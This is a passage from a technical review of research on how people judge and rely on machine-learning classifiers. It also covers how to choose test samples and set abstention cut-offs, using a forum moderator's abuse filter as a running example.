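All six effects were statistically significant, but even the largest was modest. Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The 90% and 95% groups differed little from each other, as did the other three. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, summarise the change as a rise in agreement with the model from about 75% to about 80%. Paying half the participants ten cents for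 each correct answer made no detectable difference.

After the feedback, people in every group agreed with the model more often, including those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. That group should have agreed with it less often if they were comparing the two figures. An exploratory analysis suggested that people instead compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 people had been at least as accurate as the model on the first 20 events. But no group went without feedback, so tiredness or practice could also explain part of the increase.

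Yin and colleagues then varied the observed accuracy. They told 757 new people that a model was 60% or 90% accurate, then showed them the model getting either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 events right. People who had been told 90% still followed the model more than people who had been told 60% when it got all 20 right, but the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect when it got 11 right.

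In the last experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was either 50% or 90%. This time the stated accuracy mattered even after people saw the classifier get only 11 out of 20 cases right, so poor observed performance probably weakens the stated figure's influence without removing it. Observed accuracy affected reliance whichever figure people had read.

### How much weight 20 cases deserve

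Suppose a supplier reports 90% accuracy on 500 held-out cases, and a user then sees the classifier get 16 of 20 right. If both sets are random samples of the same kind of input, every case should count equally, and the best estimate is (450 + 16)/(500 + 20), or 89.6%. The 20 new cases barely change the estimate. A classifier with 90% accuracy would get 16 or fewer of 20 right about 13% of the time.

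The answer changes if the user's inputs may differ from the supplier's. Let s be the typical size of the resulting change in accuracy, which could go in either direction. The held-out figure is now uncertain for two reasons: the 500 cases are only a sample, and the classifier may do better or worse on the user's data. A standard way to combine two uncertain estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The weight on the observed figure is then:

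(v/500 + s²) / (v/500 + s² + v/20)

Here v is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For an accuracy of 85%, v is about 0.13.

| Typical change in accuracy | Weight on the 20 observed cases | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 89.6% |
| 5 points | 30% | 87.0% |
| 10 points | 62% | 83.8% |
| 20 points | 86% | 81.4% |

The supplier's stated figure and the figure from the 20 observed cases deserve equal weight when the typical change is about 8 points. If the typical change is 10 points, the observed cases would get 61% of the weight even if the supplier had tested the classifier on 500,000 held-out cases.

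This arithmetic assumes that the 20 cases are a random sample of the user's own inputs. In the speed-dating experiments, the researchers instead selected events that would produce the observed accuracy they wanted, and the participants had no way to know this. A moderator who picks the comments by hand also has a non-random sample, but might be aware of it.

A large gap between a classifier's stated accuracy and the accuracy people see is evidence that something has changed. A classifier with 90% accuracy would get 11 or fewer of 20 right only about six times in 100,000. Someone who has read 90% and then sees 11 out of 20 should doubt that the stated figure applies, so it was reasonable for participants to give that figure little weight.

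A classifier with 60% accuracy would get 20 out of 20 right only about four times in 100,000, so people who had read 60% and then saw a perfect run should have disregarded that figure. Yet they still followed the model less than people who had read 90%. People may be quicker to disregard a high stated accuracy than a low one, but this is tentative because the 11-out-of-20 and 20-out-of-20 groups worked on different events and Yin and colleagues could not compare them directly.

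Yin and colleagues think it is probably desirable for people to rely on their own observations when the held-out data are a poor match for real use. They also warn that a few early mistakes could lead people to distrust an accurate model, and recommend that designers show how uncertain a score on a small set is.

### What people make of a percentage

A stated accuracy can influence people even when it gives them no reason to follow the classifier. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. Without help, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The classifier was right 87% of the time. People who saw its labels reached 62%, and those also told it was about 87% accurate reached 75%.

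Lai and Tan then showed other groups the same labels with a false accuracy of 70%, 60% or 50%. These groups followed the labels less than people who had been shown 87%. Half of the reviews in the collection were fake, so a classifier with 50% accuracy would be no better than a coin toss. Yet people shown that figure still followed the labels more than people shown no figure.

When a stated accuracy of 50% was followed by the explanation that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the classifier about 10% less often, which was about as often as people who had seen no accuracy figure. The explanation only restated the 50%, so some people had apparently not worked out what that figure meant.

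Other irrelevant details had a similar effect. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words in the reviews, as if to explain the classifier's choice, people followed its labels more often than when they saw the labels alone.

In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people who read that the classifier's accuracy was 60% or 70% behaved much like those who read no accuracy figure. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. People who can't tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for questioning a classifier's label, so any sign that someone has measured its accuracy may reassure them.

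A classifier can also give a confidence score with each label. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) report in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that these scores affect how accurate people think a model is. But the model's stated and observed accuracy generally have more influence on whether people follow its predictions, especially once they have seen how it performs.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

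*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) proposes that when people aren't told a model's accuracy and don't have the correct answers to check it against, they judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure of the answer.

Lu and Yin first had 315 people predict speed-dating outcomes and rate their confidence. They then chose 20 events on which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of these events. Lu and Yin then constructed three sets of model predictions, each also right on 14 of the 20 events but with mistakes on different events.

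| Agreement with the majority | Correct where the majority was right (14 events) | Correct where the majority was wrong (6 events) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 70% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 70% |
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 70% |

Each of 301 new participants worked through the 20 events with one of these models and received no feedback. They then worked through ten more events that people found hard to predict, on which all three models made identical predictions. People who had used the 100% model followed these predictions more often than people who had used the 40% model, even when the predictions were wrong. They also rated their model as more accurate, competent and reliable.

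The 100% model made all six of the majority's mistakes. A participant who shared those mistakes would have counted them as correct answers and might have thought the model was perfect. The 40% model was right on all six, but the same participant would have counted those answers as errors. People relied least on the 40% model, although it was the only one of the three that could have corrected every shared mistake.

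Agreement can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If there are two possible labels and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the share of cases they agree on is hm + (1 − h)(1 − m), where h is the person's accuracy and m is the classifier's. If both are right 70% of the time, they will agree on only 58% of cases. Someone who treats agreement as accuracy will underestimate a classifier whose mistakes are unrelated to their own, and overestimate one that makes many of the same mistakes.

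The shortcut works perfectly when h is 100%, as it is for a personal filter, where the user's own preference is the correct label. But a moderator who applies a forum's written rules can be wrong. If both the moderator and the filter take a harmless dialect phrase for an insult, the moderator will count the filter's mistake as a success.

Knowing the model's accuracy mostly removed the effect. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin varied agreement and accuracy. After 20 events, they told each person that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, people's reliance depended on that figure, and earlier agreement had no significant effect overall. When the accuracy was 80%, people still rated the model that had agreed with them as more competent, but they did not follow it more.

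A third experiment, with 402 people and again without feedback, tested whether people's confidence in their own judgments affected how much they relied on the model. If they had felt sure on the cases where they agreed with the model, disagreeing with it on other cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance. If they had mostly felt unsure on the cases where they agreed, confident disagreement made no significant difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they know little about a task may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know.

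### Some mistakes count more than others

People may misjudge how many cases a classifier got right even when they have just seen every one. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed 225 people 30 sentences from descriptions of either a jacket or a laptop, each with a label. Participants marked each label as right or wrong, then estimated how many had been right, without being told the correct answers.

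The researchers had asked 54 other people to label the sentences, so they knew how hard each one was. Everyone had correctly labelled "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" as a jacket, but people had split roughly in half on "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Three of the five invented classifiers made eight mistakes each, on sentences of different difficulty.

| Classifier | Actual accuracy | Average estimate |
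|---|---|---|
| Eight mistakes on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Eight mistakes on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Eight mistakes on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| No mistakes, sentences of mixed difficulty | 100% | 82% |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily when people make their estimate. People also tended to accept a label when they were in doubt. When the classifier's mistakes were on the impossible sentences, it labeled only two of those ten correctly, but participants agreed with 67% of its labels for them.

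The result for perfect classifiers is harder to explain by memory alone. With mixed sentences, participants marked 89% of the labels as right but later estimated that only 82% were right. They may have marked some labels as right despite doubts, then remembered those doubts when making the estimate. Two attention checks, which looked like ordinary sentences but required the answer "no", may also have lowered the estimates slightly.

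These are averages, and individual estimates varied with a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points. The average estimate of mistakes on difficult sentences was exactly right, but many participants' estimates were far from correct. Anyone who used such an estimate to predict accuracy on new sentences would also face the sampling error for 30 cases, about 8 points at this accuracy.

In this experiment, people misjudged the sample itself because they had to work out the correct labels themselves and could not always do so. This conflicts with some psychologists' view that people summarise a sample accurately and go wrong only when they generalise from it. A moderator can avoid the labelling problem by using an answer key. Without one, a moderator who judges a filter by scrolling through its decisions will probably be harsher on a filter that misses a blatant insult than on one that misreads a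 borderline joke.

### When the inputs change

People may go on using a classifier after its inputs have changed. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) studies covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. This could happen when thousands of teenagers join a forum. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) argues that experiments should include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases. Classifiers tend to do worse on unfamiliar cases, which gives people more chance to improve on the classifiers' answers.

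The last speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues gives some evidence on how people respond to a change in accuracy they can't see. Participants saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 events right. On the next 20, the model made the same predictions for everyone and was right 80% of the time. Participants didn't learn the results of individual events, so they could not easily tell whether its accuracy had changed. Those who had seen the model do better on the first 20 events followed it more on the next 20.

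This was reasonable, since the participants' most recent score was the best evidence they had. But it means that a classifier's early record can keep influencing people after it has stopped being accurate. Yin and colleagues ask how long people would take to notice that a model does much worse in use than its stated accuracy suggests, but their experiment was too short to answer that.

Lu and Yin's participants formed their opinion of a model on events where they felt confident, then applied that opinion to events where they did not. The researchers had arranged for the model to be right on 70% of both sets, but ordinary classifiers often do worse on cases that people also find hard.

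### Analogies, lessons and debugging

Researchers have tried several ways to help people judge a classifier better. In a 2023 study, He and colleagues at Delft University of Technology explained a system's stated accuracy with analogies to something more familiar. They were testing the idea that people don't follow accurate systems often enough because they don't understand what the accuracy figure means. In the main experiment, 281 people predicted whether loan applicants would qualify, with help from a system that was 75% accurate. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw analogies from several areas of life.

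The analogies did not significantly improve how people used the system in either experiment, even among people who were poor with numbers. They had a limited effect on self-reported trust, but this did not lead to better decisions. The researchers concluded that people probably overestimated their own ability at the task. Someone who expects to be right 85% of the time has no reason to follow a system that is right 75% of the time, even if they understand the figure.

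That explanation may not apply to every task. When Lai and Tan asked people how many fake and genuine reviews they had identified correctly, about 42% chose the right range, 40% underestimated their score and 18% overestimated it.

Another approach is to teach people how classifiers work and fail. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studies lessons in machine learning. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tests an exercise in which people look for a classifier's mistakes themselves.

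The study's 234 participants judged hotel reviews in two batches of ten, with help from a classifier that was right on eight in each batch. Between the batches, 177 of them did the debugging exercise. They examined eight more reviews in which the software had highlighted the words that influenced the classifier. For each review, they corrected the highlights, said whether the label was right and then received feedback. The other 57 judged eight more reviews without feedback.

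The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Across all groups, people thought on average that it had been right on 5.8 of the ten reviews in each batch, when it had been right on eight. Their estimates of their own final answers were much closer, at 6.6 and 6.4 out of ten, compared with an actual average of 6.4. They did not realize that the classifier was more accurate than they were.

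After the exercise, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, a statistically significant drop. The rate at which they switched to the classifier's answer when they disagreed with it fell from 34% to 28%. In the group that saw the classifier's failures first, this rate fell from 39% to 29%. He, Bharos and Gadiraju suspect a bad first impression was the cause, although the differences between groups that saw the cases in different orders were not significant.

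The choice of examples may also have contributed. The classifier was wrong on four of the eight reviews in the exercise, compared with two in ten in the ordinary batches. The researchers chose this mix to encourage a critical attitude without revealing the classifier's real accuracy. But participants had no way to know that the exercise contained an unusually high share of mistakes, so it was in effect an unrepresentative validation set. Someone who teaches moderators about a filter by showing them its worst failures could likewise make them reject good labels.

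Direct warnings have had more encouraging results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warning people about AI errors made them less likely to adopt an AI system's biases in their own decisions. But people can't learn from a general warning how often a particular classifier is wrong, and if the classifier is good, the warning could make them rely on it too little, as the debugging exercise did.

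Yin and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of having people label some cases themselves before they see the classifier's answers, then showing them how well they and the classifier did. A moderator could do this with 20 random comments that other moderators had already labelled. With so few comments the comparison would be rough, but it would at least address the mistake in the debugging study, where people underestimated a classifier that was more accurate than they were.

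There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people see a language-model classifier's stated accuracy and a set of observed cases, then estimate how many new inputs it will label correctly. Their estimates would show how much weight they give to the stated accuracy and to the observed cases, without being affected by their opinion of their own ability.

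## Choosing which examples to check

A moderator may check comments to find out what kinds of mistake a filter makes or how often it makes them, and a sample that works well for one purpose usually works badly for the other.

Suppose the filter gives a confidence score with each label, and half of its labels are wrong on the 1,000 comments with the lowest scores. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it mislabels 1,000 of the forum's 10,000 comments, including 500 outside this low-confidence group. If the moderator draws 20 comments from the low-confidence group, about ten of the filter's labels will be wrong. If the moderator draws 20 from the whole forum, about two will be wrong, and there is a 12% chance that none will be.

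The low-confidence comments give the moderator five times as many mistakes to learn from. But the filter classifies only about 50% of them correctly, and a moderator who took this figure for its overall accuracy would badly underestimate the filter.

### Three ways to search for mistakes

*Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that helps people without technical training test a program that sorts messages by topic. The tool shows which messages most need checking, and the user marks each label as right or wrong. The researchers tried three ways of ranking the messages.

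- **Low confidence.** The classifier gives every topic a probability, and the tool looks at the highest one. A message with 30% for cars and 28% for motorcycles comes before a message with 95% for religion.
- **Distance from the training examples.** The tool compares the words in a message with the words in each training message. The cosine distance between two messages is 1 if they have no words in common and 0 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Messages with the largest average distance come first, because the classifier has learned from nothing like them.
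- **Missing features.** The tool finds the 20 words that best separate the topics and counts how many of them each message contains. Messages with the fewest come first, because they give the classifier little to go on.

A moderator who writes a prompt has no training set to measure distance from, but software could measure how far each new comment is from the ones the moderator has already checked.

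### What the simulations found

In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (2014), Groce, Kulesza and colleagues tested these methods on newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and one Enron employee's email. They trained two kinds of classifier on 100 to 2,000 items, then had each method choose 5 to 25 other items to check. They used the existing labels as the correct answers.

All three methods found more mistakes than random selection in all six combinations of data and classifier. Choosing examples with low confidence found the most mistakes in five combinations, and choosing by distance found the most in the sixth. The most accurate Reuters classifier was wrong on 3.5% of all stories but on 63% of those chosen for low confidence. A user who checked 20 of the low-confidence stories would see about 13 mistakes, compared with fewer than one, on average, in 20 random stories. But that user would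 also estimate the classifier's accuracy at about 37% from those stories, when it was really 96.5%.

Groce and colleagues also simulated how people might choose examples without help. One method chose the most typical examples of each topic, and another chose messages containing the most of the 20 informative words. These usually found no more mistakes than random selection and sometimes significantly fewer, because even a poor classifier tends to get typical examples right. Similarly, a moderator who picks ten obvious insults and ten friendly remarks will probably see few of the filter's mistakes.

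Choosing by low confidence puts the classifier's confident mistakes at the bottom of the list. Groce and colleagues call these "surprise failures" and counted any wrong label with a confidence above 50% as a possible case. Choosing by low confidence was useless for finding them. Choosing by distance found them significantly more often than random selection in three of the six combinations, at every cut-off tested between 50% and 90%. Choosing by missing features did so in two combinations, but only at some cut-offs.

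Distance did poorly when one of the classifiers sorted newsgroup posts. The newsgroups overlapped in subject, so Groce and colleagues suspect that most of the mistakes were on ambiguous posts, not unusual ones.

The methods might also have found many copies of the same fault. To check, the researchers repeated the simulations with only one item from each group of similar ones. At worst, the two best methods found moderately fewer mistakes.

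### Ten minutes with each version

Kulesza and colleagues tested the tool with 48 people, none of whom had studied computer science beyond an introductory course. Each person used three versions with suggestions and one without, for ten minutes each. Every session had a new set of 200 messages on cars, motorcycles, computers or religion. The classifier was 85% accurate, so each set contained 30 mistakes.

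| Version | Average number of mistakes found | Helpfulness (out of 7) | People who found one confident mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 | 9 of 24 |
| Distance | 10.3 | 5.0 | 11 of 25 |
| Missing features | 10.0 | 4.6 | 19 of 23 |
| No suggestions | 6.5 | 2.9 | Not reported |

People found nearly twice as many mistakes with the low-confidence version as without suggestions, though fewer than half of the 30. The confident mistake in the last column was a short message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, which the classifier put under computers instead of religion. The message contained none of the informative words, so the missing-features version gave it top priority. This is only one message, and the researchers chose it because few people had found it, but it fits the simulations. Kulesza and colleagues hoped to combine the methods in future.

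The suggestions may not explain the whole improvement. In the three versions that had them, when someone marked a label as right or wrong, the tool also copied the mark to similar messages with the same predicted topic. On average, 55 user actions produced marks on 117 of the 200 messages.

Copied "right" marks were correct 92% of the time and copied "wrong" marks 19% of the time. Since the classifier started out right on 85% of messages and wrong on 15%, marking messages at random would have been almost as accurate. The tool added about 55 copied "right" marks per session, so at 92% accuracy about four of them would have hidden a mistake. Kulesza and colleagues nevertheless say users could safely skip messages with these marks when looking for mistakes. A bar on the screen showed how many messages had marks, whether or not the marks were correct, and two people reached 100%.

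Participants rated their success higher with suggestions than without, but Kulesza and colleagues do not report asking them how accurate the classifier was. Someone who has just found 12 mistakes near the top of a sorted list could easily think the classifier is less accurate than it is. In the debugging exercise with hotel reviews, people relied less on a good classifier after seeing it misclassify four out of eight reviews.

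### Checking only what the classifier flags

Label Sleuth (Shnarch, Halfon and colleagues, 2022) is a free program for building text classifiers without coding. It looks for one kind of text at a time, such as sentences about an animal's habitat. To check the classifier, users can label 50 items that the program draws at random from those the classifier has marked as positive. The share that the classifier got right is an estimate of its precision.

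Shnarch and colleagues chose this check partly because a separate test set would require users to label more examples. Cross-validation would be misleading because the labelled examples come from keyword searches and active learning, and Levonian's simulations showed how choosing examples in such ways distorts it. Levonian approves of the check in a note titled *Research paper*, because many text-classification problems depend mainly on precision. Levonian would also like the program to recommend different texts depending on what the user wants to evaluate.

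After the check, the program adds the 50 items to the training data. This makes good use of the labels, but the precision estimate then applies to the previous version of the classifier. The user also can't fairly test the new version on the same 50 items.

The check also gives no information about recall, because it never includes an item that the classifier missed. The moderator's filter flags 1,400 comments, of which 450 are abusive. Its recall is 90% if it missed 50 other abusive comments, but only 50% if it missed 450. A random sample of 50 flagged comments would look the same in both cases. Shnarch and colleagues consider recall impractical to estimate when positive items are rare.

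Software can reduce the labelling needed by giving likely positives a higher chance of selection, recording each item's chance, and weighting the items to correct for the uneven sampling. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) reports that methods of this kind reduced the mean squared error of precision and recall estimates by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with random sampling, with smaller gains for accuracy. The correction doesn't work if the moderator takes only the 20 comments with the lowest confidence, because the other comments had no chance of selection.

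### Writing the test cases first

Yang and colleagues proposed a tool that would have users choose test cases before it built a classifier. Users would look through their data and pick examples, along with the output they expected for each. If they picked only positive examples, as the people interviewed commonly did, the tool would prompt them to add negative ones. After building the classifier, it would show the classifier's answer for each test case, so users would see more than a single accuracy figure.

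Choosing the cases first stops users from picking the ones they have already seen the classifier get right. But a warning about missing negatives would not make the set representative. The moderator's ten abusive and ten acceptable comments would not trigger the warning, although only one comment in 20 on the forum is abusive. To give a better warning, the tool would need to know what share of the forum's comments are abusive. Yang and colleagues presented the design as a starting point for other researchers and did not test it.

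In *CoAutoML*, Starkova and Howley (2026) built what they describe as the first working version. Users upload a table of data, such as house prices or exam results, and a language model helps them describe it. They then enter at least two test cases, and the program trains a model and shows its predictions beside the expected answers. The program doesn't yet handle text, so it couldn't build a comment filter.

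Sixteen people tried it, 13 of them with little or no coding experience. Few entered more than the required two test cases. Three thought the test cases were the training data, and one of them said the model would not be trustworthy without many more. Comparing predicted and expected answers still helped some people. One participant said the evaluation figures meant little until they could see the two side by side.

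Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in doing machine-learning tasks alone with the tool at a median of 6 out of 7. Two test cases give little reason for confidence in any particular model. Classifiers that predicted students' grades were right only 39% of the time on average, and a classifier that accurate would get two random cases both right about 15% of the time.

Starkova and Howley studied whether the tool helped people set goals, understand machine learning and feel in control. They did not compare people's estimates of a model's accuracy with its real accuracy, or test the effect of a warning about skewed cases. That part of Yang and colleagues' proposal still seems untested.

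### Test cases from a language model

Newer tools write test cases for people working on a prompt. *PromptPex* (2025) describes one that works out the rules in a prompt and generates inputs to test them. In its evaluation, a second language model judged whether each output broke a rule, and the researchers considered a set of tests better if it exposed more violations. This is a sensible way to judge a search for faults, but the better the tests are by this measure, the less the prompt's score on them resembles its accuracy in ordinary use.

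*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the moderator's situation. Participants wrote a prompt to moderate comments according to a detailed policy. The full tool let them generate test comments, explore variations on a comment the prompt had got wrong, and get suggestions for rewording the prompt. With the simpler version, they had to type in test comments themselves. Both versions started with the same three examples. Because the full tool combines several kinds of help, comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of generating comments.

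No 2025 or 2026 study seems to measure whether generated test cases help people estimate a classifier's accuracy on real inputs. Generated comments could suggest kinds of abuse the moderator had not thought of, but the moderator would still have to label them. A language model is also unlikely to generate insults in the forum's slang if that slang is missing from its training data and prompt.

### Keeping the two samples apart

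The moderator can avoid the conflict by using one set of comments to improve the filter and another to measure it. Participants in Kulesza and colleagues' study checked about 55 messages in ten minutes, which gives a rough idea of how long checking takes.

| Sample | How to choose it | Comments to label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding | 20 with low confidence, 10 unlike any checked before, 10 invented or generated | 40 | 7 minutes |
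| Flagged comments | At random | 50 | 9 minutes |
| Unflagged comments | At random | 300 | 55 minutes |

The moderator first tests the prompt on the fault-finding sample and revises it, repeating this as often as seems useful but not treating the score as an estimate of accuracy. Once the prompt is final, the moderator runs the filter on the forum's comments and draws the two random samples. If the results lead to another revision, those 350 comments become tuning data. The moderator can add the mistakes among them to the fault-finding sample, but the new version needs fresh random samples.

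Suppose 16 of the 50 flags are correct, as in the earlier example, and two of the 300 unflagged comments are abusive. At that rate, about 57 of all 8,600 unflagged comments would be abusive, and recall would be about 89%. But even if the moderator knew that exactly 450 flags were correct, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 69% to 98%.

The same labels give a good estimate of accuracy. The filter flagged 14% of the comments, so the moderator can weight the results for flagged and unflagged comments by 14% and 86%. The estimate is 90%, with a typical error of about one percentage point. A simple random sample would need about 900 comments to be as precise.

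It makes sense to label the flagged comments first. If precision is too low for automatic removal, the moderator can reject the filter after nine minutes and skip the 300 unflagged comments.

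## How a classifier withholds a label, and when the rule fails

About two-thirds of the filter's flags on the forum would be wrong, but the moderator could still use it to label only the comments it is likely to get right and leave the rest for a person to read. The filter would give each label a confidence score and abstain when the score fell below a cut-off. If the moderator picks the cut-off by checking labelled comments, the choice of comments matters as much as it did for measuring accuracy.

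### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and set out the trade-off between errors and abstentions in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and abstaining costs c. Let p be the probability that the filter's preferred label for a comment is right. The expected cost of giving the label is:

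p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Giving the label is therefore at least as good when 1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as:

p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong label causes the moderator five times as much trouble as reading a comment, c is 0.2, and the filter should give a label only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Mazzoni and Failla used the same cut-off, 0.8, for moderation. With two possible labels, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the filter should never abstain if c is above 0.5.

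The rule doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

If the two kinds of mistake have different penalties, each label needs its own cut-off. Suppose the penalty is 1 for missing an abusive comment, 2 for removing an acceptable one and still 0.2 for abstaining. The filter should then remove a comment if the probability of abuse is at least 90%, leave it up if the probability is at most 20%, and abstain in between.

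People often find it hard to choose a value for c. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two alternatives. The user can set a maximum error rate and have the classifier label as many inputs as possible without exceeding it, or set the share of inputs to label and have the classifier keep the error rate as low as possible.

### Coverage and selective error

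Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier labels. Selective error is the error rate among those inputs:

selective error = (share of all inputs labelled wrongly) / coverage

The table shows ten invented comments in order of confidence. The last two columns in each row give the coverage and selective error if the moderator sets the cut-off at that comment's score.

| Score | Comment | Filter's label | Right? | Coverage | Selective error |
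|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Crude insult | Abusive | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | Thanks for advice | Acceptable | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | Insult in the forum's slang | Acceptable | No | 30% | 33% |
| 0.94 | Question about the rules | Acceptable | Yes | 40% | 25% |
| 0.91 | Open threat | Abusive | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.88 | Link to an article | Acceptable | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.81 | Polite disagreement | Acceptable | Yes | 70% | 14% |
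| 0.72 | Insult with a misspelt swear word | Abusive | Yes | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.63 | Complaint that quotes an insult | Abusive | No | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | Sarcastic insult | Acceptable | No | 100% | 30% |

Without a cut-off, the filter mislabels three of the ten comments. A cut-off of 0.72 removes two of those mistakes and lowers selective error to one in eight. Raising the cut-off further increases selective error at first, because the filter withholds correct labels but still mislabels the slang insult. That mistake disappears only above 0.96, where the filter labels just two comments.

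With better scores, a classifier that abstains on some inputs can have a lower error rate than any classifier that labels every input. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) gives an example with a low-risk and a high-risk group. The groups' measurements follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the curves overlap, even the best possible classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time if it labels every input. If it abstains in the middle of the overlap, its selective error can be 5%.

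If the two groups are equally large, the classifier has to abstain on about 43% of cases to reach a selective error of 5%. The cut-off is then a probability of about 86%. Selective error is well below 14% because most of the labelled cases are far above the cut-off.

### Setting the cut-off from labelled comments

Chow's rule assumes that p is a true probability, but a filter's confidence score may not be one. Labels with a score of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore sets the cut-off from labelled data. Its method works best if correct labels tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, but the scores don't have to be probabilities.

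Suppose the moderator fixes a cut-off before looking at the results, 12 of the 20 comments pass it, and the filter is right on all 12. If the comments are a random sample, the usual calculation for a perfect score gives a 95% upper limit on selective error of 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%.

The same kind of limit is 28% for all 20 comments, two of which the filter got wrong. Abstention cut the observed error from 10% to zero, but it lowered the upper limit by only six points because fewer comments now count as evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes more generally that estimates of selective error become unstable when coverage is very low.

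To support a claim that selective error is at most 5%, the moderator needs 59 labelled comments above the cut-off, all classified correctly by the filter (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). If the filter makes one mistake, the number rises to 93. At 60% coverage, getting 59 takes about 98 random comments. Even a filter with a true selective error of 2% would have only a 30% chance of classifying all 59 correctly.

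Trying several cut-offs on the same comments weakens the evidence further. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and they divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the steps. With 20 comments there are five steps, so each is allowed a 1% chance of failure, and the upper limit on the error rate for 12 correct out of 12 rises from 22% to 32%.

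*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid splitting the allowance. The user puts the cut-offs in order in advance, usually strictest first, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. This works poorly on a very small set, because the strictest cut-off may leave so few comments that it fails even if the filter labels them all correctly.

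Like a confidence interval, this guarantee applies to the procedure. At most 5% of moderators who chose a cut-off this way would end up with a selective error above their target. An individual label can still have a much lower chance of being right than the target implies, and the error rate in any one batch can exceed the target by chance.

The method works well with thousands of labelled examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set a cut-off for a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. They set a target error rate of 1% and allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it. The network labelled 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. When it had to label every image, its error rate was about 6.5%.

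*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a small experiment with much less labelled data, compared five kinds of confidence score for an image classifier with 93% accuracy. Testing 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size left such a small allowance for each that a cut-off needed at least 171 labelled images without a mistake to support a 5% error limit. With 1,000 labelled images, one of the best scores let the classifier label 85% of new images with an observed error of about 2%. With 250, two of the five scores had no cut-off that passed, so a classifier using either would have to abstain on every image.

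### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of plausible labels. Suppose the moderator has 99 labelled comments. When a new comment arrives, the software tries the label "abusive" and scores how strange the comment looks with that label, for example by subtracting the filter's confidence in the label from 1. It scores the 99 labelled comments the same way, using their correct labels. If the new comment's score is among the highest 5% of the 100, the software rules out "abusive". It then repeats the test with "acceptable".

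Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into an abstention rule. If one label remains, the classifier gives it. If both remain, the comment is ambiguous and the classifier abstains. If neither remains, the comment fits neither class well, which they treat as a sign of novelty, and the classifier also abstains.

The method assumes that the labelled and new comments are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It assumes nothing else about how the data are distributed, or about how good the classifier is. Comments that the moderator picked by hand aren't exchangeable with new ones.

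The usual guarantee is that the set contains the correct label 95% of the time, which is not the same as a selective error of 5%. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so:

selective error = (5% − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

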